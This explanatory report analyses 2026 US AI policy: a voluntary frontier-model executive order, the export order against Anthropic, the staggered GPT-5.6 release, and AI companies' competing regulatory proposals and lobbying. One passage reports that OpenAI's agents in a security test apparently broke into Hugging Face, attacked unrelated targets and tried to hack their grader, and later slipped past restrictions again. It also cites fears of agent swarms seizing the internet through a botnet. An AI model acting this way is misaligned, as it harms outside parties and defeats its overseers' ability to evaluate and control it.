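Ten days before the export order, Trump signed an executive order stating that developers would not have to seek permission. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary system. The NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners, and can choose those partners together with officials.

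Lobbying probably made the order milder. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and officials had considered making government approval mandatory. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May, saying he disliked parts of the text and feared it would hurt the United States in competition with China. The technology industry had been pressing him over the order, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had objected to him in person, according to Business Standard. Trump may have shared these objections anyway, but he signed a shorter, voluntary version within weeks of hearing them.

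The section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. But a later clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's export controls. The government could therefore promise on June 2 not to require licences for AI models, then cut off foreigners' access to two of them on June 12, without contradicting the text.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it announced a small preview. It sent officials the names of customers for the preview, and the officials gave feedback. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI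 agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company said it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

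The official was right about the law, but OpenAI knew what had just happened to a competitor. It made a concession it had said it disliked and released its model sooner than it might have by refusing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". The critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan worry that companies have no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal.

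This informal system can delay a release as a licensing law could, but it leaves companies fewer ways to resist. They can lobby against a bill for months and challenge a law in court, whereas a private request has no text to amend and gives a judge little to review. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use such a system against companies it was in conflict with, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

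Anthropic called the executive order an important step in strengthening American leadership in AI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI also welcomed the order, but wanted Congress to go further and make testing compulsory.

### Invitations from abroad

Foreign politicians saw both disputes as a chance to attract Anthropic. After the company's clash with the Pentagon, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, invited it to expand in his city, and the British government also courted it. After the June export order, Austria's state secretary, Alexander Pröll, proposed that the EU host the company.

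Anthropic's expansion in London is weak evidence that the invitation worked, because OpenAI was expanding there too and had no dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic kept its head office in San Francisco, and it doesn't appear to have taken up Pröll's idea.

Some news aggregators wrongly attribute to Anthropic another writer's call for the company to leave the United States. Anthropic's two main statements on the export order, from June 12 and June 30, don't mention relocation. In the first, the company apologised to customers, called the order a misunderstanding and promised to restore access. In the second, it thanked the researchers and companies that helped and set out the promises to the government. Anthropic may have discussed a move in private, as OpenAI's executives reportedly discussed leaving California, but nothing suggests that it threatened to leave.

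A threat to relocate would have been strange in June, because moving the two models abroad would have broken the order that Anthropic wanted lifted and might have convinced officials that they had been right to worry. But a country can lose skilled researchers even if no company threatens to leave. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry quoted by Kahn, expected the order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go back to China.

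### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share offering days before the export order, so it had to explain both disputes to potential investors. Its prospectus, which became public in October, contains more than 90 pages of risk factors, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports two warnings from Anthropic's prospectus. The first is that the company could lose significant revenue because of the Pentagon's designation and Trump's order to federal agencies. The second is that the government could again impose restrictions like those in June, which could damage the company's reputation with customers, staff and investors however they ended.

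The company also says that its public views on AI safety could provoke "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). These could include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfair treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect employees, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico's. The visa risk is serious because the company depends on researchers from many countries.

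Companies list almost anything that could go wrong as a risk factor, since shareholders may sue over a danger they weren't told about, so the list isn't a forecast. This prospectus also warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Its warnings about the government carry more weight than most, because two of the events had already happened and a judge had called one of them retaliation.

Anthropic told investors that its views might lead officials to punish it. Most companies that argue about regulation risk only losing the argument, and figures on lobbying spending don't capture this further risk. A company that fears punishment may keep quiet about a rule it dislikes, or about one it supports.

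The warnings did not deter investors from the record share offering. Anthropic also told investors about its plan for more data centers abroad. The plan is the closest the company has come to relocating, but it attached no demand to it.

### How far one company's case generalises

| Response | Pentagon dispute | June export order |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation | Two lawsuits, with one win and one loss | No known lawsuit |
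| Compliance | Refused the contract terms | Complied the same day |
| Negotiation | Contract talks failed | Succeeded within 18 days |
| Safety cooperation | Kept working with CAISI | Promised more |
| Market withdrawal | None by choice | Worldwide shutdown, in order to comply |
| Relocation | No public threat | No public threat |

The shutdown is the only response that could be read as either compliance or a pressure tactic. It went further than the order, which let Americans keep using both models, and cutting off American businesses could have put pressure on the government. There is no evidence that Anthropic intended this. Anthropic said it could not check nationality in real time, which is plausible for a product with users all over the world.

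Anthropic probably sued the Pentagon but not the Commerce Department because the Pentagon wanted it to give up a principle, while the Commerce Department only wanted a flaw fixed, which took a new classifier and two weeks' work. Export controls are also much harder to challenge in court, and Anthropic had good reason to settle quickly because it was about to sell shares.

This makes the June order a weak test of how developers would respond to an expensive safety law. Compliance cost little, and the dispute ended before anyone could have planned a move. An export order is also the kind of rule that is hardest to escape by moving abroad, so Anthropic's silence about relocation doesn't show that it would stay silent about relocating if it faced, say, a limit on new data centers.

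Anthropic is an unusual case because it had publicly supported a government power to block dangerous models, so threatening to relocate at the first use of such a power would have embarrassed it. Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, might have been more confrontational. OpenAI, a competitor with different politics, also complained, complied and sent staff to help the testers in the case of GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond Anthropic. But the two cases aren't independent, because OpenAI was responding to the same administration in the same month, with Anthropic's experience in mind.

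Each company also faced the government alone. Developers might fight a law that covered all of them harder than Anthropic fought the June order, because they could lobby together, or they might accept it more easily, because none would have to fear losing customers to an exempt competitor. A general rule that delayed several companies' models for months would be a better test, but the United States has not yet passed one.

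## Why do some AI companies now ask for regulation?

Some AI companies seem to ask for regulation because they are worried about their own models and can't slow down alone without falling behind competitors. They also want to avoid more surprise orders like the one that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. But regulatory capture explains two of these companies' positions better than worry does. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have overridden some state safety laws, and OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits.

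The companies also mean different things by regulation. By December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted regulators to be able to block a model, while OpenAI was proposing limits that developers would agree on among themselves. Meta had signed a voluntary accord but was not among the companies asking for more.

### The calls from July to September

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei each published a plan for regulating AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

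Later that month OpenAI found that during a security test its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave this incident as one of two reasons to slow down. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors.

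Amodei proposed three steps in the September essay. First, every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to the first step. The second would need the government's help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. The essay's title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that AI companies had also endorsed.

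OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules a few days earlier, and Altman quickly supported Amodei's essay. President Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The Republican Speaker of the House largely deferred to Trump. Anyone who asked Congress for a strict law in September therefore risked little, because they could be fairly sure that it would not pass before the elections.

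### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole process.

The accord is not a law, and it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. The accord also gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a model.

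Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a significant positive step", and the signatories accepted that it might one day "make sense to codify these steps", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company that wanted to avoid a law would have good reason to sign, since it could then argue that a law was unnecessary. But Amodei also signed, and he asked for binding rules two months later, so signing is weak evidence of what a company wants.

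### Anthropic's two proposals in October

On October 16 Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, under which only a federal judge could halt a model. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

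The draft infuriated safety advocates. Shakeel Hashim of the AI publication Transformer argued that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it made it harder to block a model and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. For example, an evaluator that wanted six weeks for testing could lose the work to one that wanted two weeks.

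Anthropic had a reasonable argument for involving a judge, because an official who can act alone to stop a model can also use that power to punish a company. The draft's reliance on self-certified evaluators is harder to defend, because much of the court's evidence would come from people the developer had chosen and paid.

The day before the leak, Anthropic sent a letter with a stricter proposal to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had set up a working group to suggest ways to strengthen the state's AI laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the proposal. Outside auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying the auditors directly. If the auditors found a serious risk, the attorney general could ask a court to halt a model's release, its internal use or further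 work on it. Large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months.

Anthropic's state and federal proposals are hard to reconcile. It was asking California for public risk reports and outside auditors while circulating a federal bill that would have overridden state laws on both. After criticism, it told lawmakers that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That may be true, but preemption of state laws is the most valuable thing the industry could get from Congress, and an experienced lobbying team would normally check that clause first.

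OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations on October 20. It supported auditors inside the companies and controls for shutting down a model, but not court orders to block a risky one.

### The appeals of November 30

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed five principles for a federal law that would apply only to frontier developers.

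Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the laws Amodei wants. A developer would have to assess a frontier model's risks when it started training the model or using it internally, as well as at release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block the release, training or internal use of one that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds that a model could not pass unless safety improved to match. Amodei didn't suggest values for these thresholds.

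Dario Amodei also reversed the position Anthropic's draft had taken on state laws. He wrote that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Obeying the new rules would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused through carelessness.

Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight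 equally likely words.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

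Leaders at other companies also called for regulation. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column. Neither statement, as quoted in the column, includes a rule specific enough to legislate.

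| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Who checks the developer | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | Only the developer | An outside auditor, with no common standard | Unaffected |
| Anthropic's federal draft, October | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Evaluators who certify themselves, and whom the developer may pay | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
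| Anthropic's letter to Newsom, October | A court, if the attorney general asks | Auditors inside the company, paid from a state-run fund | California's would become stricter |
| Amodei's principles, November | Regulators | Agencies or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | Could be stricter in most areas |
| OpenAI's essay, November | Nobody named | Nobody named | No law proposed |

### The state bills that companies backed

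Companies have also supported bills in California and Illinois, which differ most on liability. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have had a defence if sued over an injury its model caused. Bullock's worry about lenient evaluators applies more strongly here, because the developer would be buying legal protection as well as a certificate.

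AB 1405, another California bill, would address part of that problem by making AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. It regulates only the auditors, so it wouldn't let anyone stop a model's release. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits of frontier developers.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported a separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have shielded a developer from liability if its model contributed to a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage. The shield would have applied only if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

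A developer can't foresee everything that customers will do with its model, which is an argument for some limit on liability. But this bill would have shielded a merely careless developer from liability in the worst cases, in exchange for reports that other states already required without offering protection. Anthropic would have benefited from the shield as much as OpenAI, so its opposition is good evidence that it doesn't support every rule that would save it money.

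### Did the incidents change their minds?

AI companies were calling for regulation before the summer's incidents, so the incidents could explain any later move to stricter demands, but not why the calls began. Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, and Amodei testified for regulation the same year. The three plans of July 2026 also appeared before OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

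Anthropic's requests became stricter. In June it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a legal process. By November Amodei was also asking for limits on training and internal use, before customers had access to a model. He wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because the models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, whereas current models show in detail how AI can go wrong.

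The companies also took steps that cost them money. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had only just sold shares to the public, which made it a difficult time to tell investors that its next product would be late.

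Neither pause is perfect evidence. OpenAI's agents had just slipped past their restrictions again, so the company might have paused whatever the law was. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei describes his company's voluntary measures as experiments. Thezvi writes that embedded evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

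Caution can also be profitable. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its safety practices and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He could therefore have written the same essay out of sincere belief or to attract recruits. Delays that hurt a company's business are better evidence of sincerity, and they suggest that both companies' worry probably goes beyond what they would need to feign.

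### A law instead of surprise orders

*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier developers told Politico in June that Trump's improvised interventions were more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The industry had donated heavily to Trump's campaign, hoping he would leave it alone. Instead, it got the export order against Anthropic and the staggered launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

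Anthropic's October draft seems to be a response to those weeks. It sets a damage threshold, requires a judge, and bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same thing, the flaw that led to the June order would almost certainly have fallen short of that threshold.

A desire for predictable rules explains much less of what Amodei asked for in November. Under his proposal, regulators would decide what counts as an unacceptable risk, and an agency would set thresholds that nobody has yet defined. A company that mainly wanted to know in advance whether it could release a model would not ask for that.

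### Who would pay for the rules?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build many small custom models can't.

Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $100 million a year. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion and 50% for one that earns $200 million. This difference supports Sacks's argument only if the rules apply to both companies. Amodei would limit them to frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act covers only those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, Broadband Breakfast reports. A startup that adapts somebody else's model would be exempt. A new company that wanted to train a frontier model would have to comply, but it would already need billions of dollars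 for computing.

The proposed waiting period could also help the leading company stay ahead. Suppose one developer finishes a powerful model on January 1 and a competitor matches it on March 1. If only the leader waits 90 days before using its model to build the next one, it starts on April 1, a month after its competitor. If the law makes both wait, the leader starts on April 1 and the competitor on May 30, so the leader keeps its two-month advantage. A company frightened of the risks would want such a law because it could be cautious without falling behind, though a cynical company might also like it because it protects the leader's position.

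Anthropic and OpenAI also support three bills that would tighten controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. The bills would raise costs for Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales, but would cost the two developers little directly. Anthropic has made serious security arguments for the controls for years, but a self-interested American developer would choose this kind of regulation first.

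The suspicion of regulatory capture is strongest on preemption. Anthropic's October draft would have created a weak federal power in exchange for removing some state rules. Amodei's later change of position is evidence against that motive, but Anthropic was by then unlikely to get preemption, because the Democrats had won Congress and Representative Lori Trahan had proposed eleven days earlier to let stricter state laws survive.

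### What they did with their money

Anthropic's political spending fits its public statements fairly well. It gave millions to the Public First network, which supported Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, legislators who wrote state AI laws. A company that only wanted to get rid of those laws would be unlikely to pay to promote the two men. But Anthropic's federal draft would have overridden parts of the laws, so its lobbying conflicted with its donations.

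The contrast is greater at OpenAI. Brockman, who co-wrote the November essay, had been one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigned against Bores. He withdrew from a second donation, perhaps because he had changed his mind or perhaps only because his employees protested. OpenAI's lobbying reports don't show whether it asked for more safety oversight or less. But its lobbying for antitrust protection matches its public position, since developers would need some protection to agree on the limits OpenAI proposes.

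Elon Musk also supported the call for a slower pace, although his company xAI had sued Colorado over its AI law. Keith reports that Google lobbies partly through the trade association CCIA, which was arguing for a single national standard the day after Hassabis's statement. An executive can ask for global limits while a trade association opposes existing state laws, and the company doesn't have to explain the difference.

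Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act could help show in 2027 why each company wants regulation. It would require independent audits and leave stricter state laws in place, and the bill as introduced also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model by emergency order. A company that mainly fears its own technology should support all of this. One that mainly wants predictable rules would accept the audits but ask that a judge approve any suspension, as Anthropic did in October. A company that wants weak rules in exchange for preemption would, regardless of what its chief executive wrote in November, lobby to restore the preemption of stricter state laws.
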